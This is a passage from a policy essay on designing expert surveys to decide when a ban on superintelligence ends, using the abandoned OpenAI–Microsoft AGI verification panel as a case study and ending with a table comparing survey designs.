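Published reasons help because readers can check an argument without trusting its author. If an expert answers 40 percent and explains that a particular safety test failed, others can look up the test. She may know of weaknesses in her argument that she doesn't mention, but her opponents have a strong incentive to point them out. If the answers were anonymous, the reasons would have to be published without names too, and company staff might have to leave out confidential evidence or risk revealing who they were.

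Experts' reasons are more useful for checking answers than for producing agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the two sides spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, and they could summarise them well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The discussion doesn't account for all of that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

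In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and arguments, and then answer again. In a survey that decides whether a ban ends, the first summary would also show strategic respondents how far they needed to move the result to cross the threshold. Organisers could reduce this problem by circulating the arguments but withholding the numbers until the final round.

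### Secret thresholds and advisory surveys

A government could keep the threshold secret so that experts couldn't aim for a figure just past it, but they would still know whether to answer high or low. Under a median rule with a public threshold of 5 percent, an expert who wants to keep the ban can write 6. If she doesn't know the threshold, her safest answer is 100. Secrecy could therefore make answers more extreme. It would also prevent the public from checking that the government had followed the law, unless officials deposited the threshold with a court beforehand and revealed it afterwards.

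An advisory survey weakens the incentive more effectively. Experts give their estimates to a minister, an agency or a legislature, which then makes the decision and is responsible for it. An expert can no longer be sure that a higher number will keep the ban, because officials may look at her reasons, notice a cluster of extreme answers or rely on other evidence. In the model of Cavaillé and colleagues, this lowers each answer's influence. Suppose a respondent's true position is 0.2 and, under a binding survey, influence matters three times as much as honesty in her choice of answer. She reports 0.8. If making the survey advisory cuts her influence to a sixth, she reports 0.3.

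An expert may still slant her answer when the survey is only advisory, as non-voting members of the Federal Reserve's committee appear to have done with their forecasts. If officials routinely discount alarming estimates, experts have a reason to exaggerate more to compensate. Morgan and Stocken's work also suggests that answers officials are free to interpret may convey no information, whereas a binding vote between two options always conveys some.

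The pressure that experts no longer face falls on the decision-maker. A company that would have lobbied a hundred researchers can instead lobby one minister, who may also face an election. Even legal independence may not be enough protection. Cavaillé and colleagues cite research by Carlos Berdejó and Daniel Chen on US appeals judges, who are appointed for life. In the weeks before a presidential election, these judges dissent and vote along partisan lines at twice their usual rate.

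A politician's decision is public, and voters know whom to blame. Legislators could give an advisory survey some of the force of a binding one by requiring the responsible body to vote within, say, 90 days of a favourable result, and to publish its reasons if it departs from the experts' view. The ban would stay in force until the vote. Officials would find it harder to ignore the survey, but a few exaggerated answers could not automatically end or prolong the ban.

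### The panel that was to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to let experts make a binding judgement about whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could originally decide this. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

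The panel's verdict would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although those rights would have expired in 2030 anyway. Reuters put the revenue share at about 20 percent, so for every $10 billion OpenAI earned in a year, about $2 billion depended on the experts' answer. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI wanted to be able to declare AGI as early as possible, while Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down.

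Neither company appears to have named a panel member or published the panel's rules. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they hadn't disclosed the criteria or even a definition of AGI. Their original 2019 contract, made public as evidence in a lawsuit, defined AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). But Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites reports that the test in a 2023 agreement was the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. In February 2026 the companies said only that the definition and the process remained the same.

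This design had two weaknesses that a survey on superintelligence would share. No later event could have proved the panel wrong about such a loosely defined milestone, and its members would have faced two companies with billions at stake. If each company had appointed half of them, the panel might have reproduced the companies' disagreement. The panel could reject a premature declaration by OpenAI, but it apparently couldn't act if OpenAI made none.

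The panel no longer has a role. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel. But Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the panel had been dropped along with the AGI clause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that no contractual trigger remained, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

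Answering questions at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Six months earlier, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have gone to the panel and put the revenue share at risk. By September, his statement was just an opinion, though it could still help sell a product.

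No record shows the panel judging anything, so it provides no evidence about how its members would have behaved. The companies instead replaced a disputed expert judgement with a date and a cap on payments, much as regulators replaced LIBOR with rates based on transactions. Legislators could also give a ban an expiry date, but that date would not depend on whether superintelligence had become safe. Two companies dividing money can accept an arbitrary date more easily than a public worried about extinction.

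### The designs compared

The table shows how far each design overcomes the two obstacles to paying for accuracy. It includes peer-based scoring for comparison.

| Design | No observed outcome | Outside interest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolve soon | Solved for the forecasts, but not for what they imply about lasting safety | Remains if the forecasts decide whether the ban ends |
| Yes-or-no answers | Remains | Each expert has only one vote, but a false vote can still pay |
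| Quadratic voting | Remains | Exaggeration costs more, but one question matters far more than the rest |
| Small random panel | Remains | Nobody can pick the members, but each has more influence |
| Exclusion of financial interests | Remains | Removes money as a motive, but not hope, fear or reputation |
| Disclosure of financial interests | Remains | Remains, but readers can take it into account |
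| Anonymity | Remains | Reduces pressure from employers and colleagues, but not the stake in the ban |
| Published reasons | Partly solved, because others can check the arguments | Remains, but a false answer needs a plausible argument |
| Secret threshold | Remains | Remains, and may lead to more extreme answers |
| Advisory survey | Remains | Weaker for experts, stronger for the decision-maker |
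| Peer-based scoring | Solved if experts share assumptions and don't coordinate | Remains |
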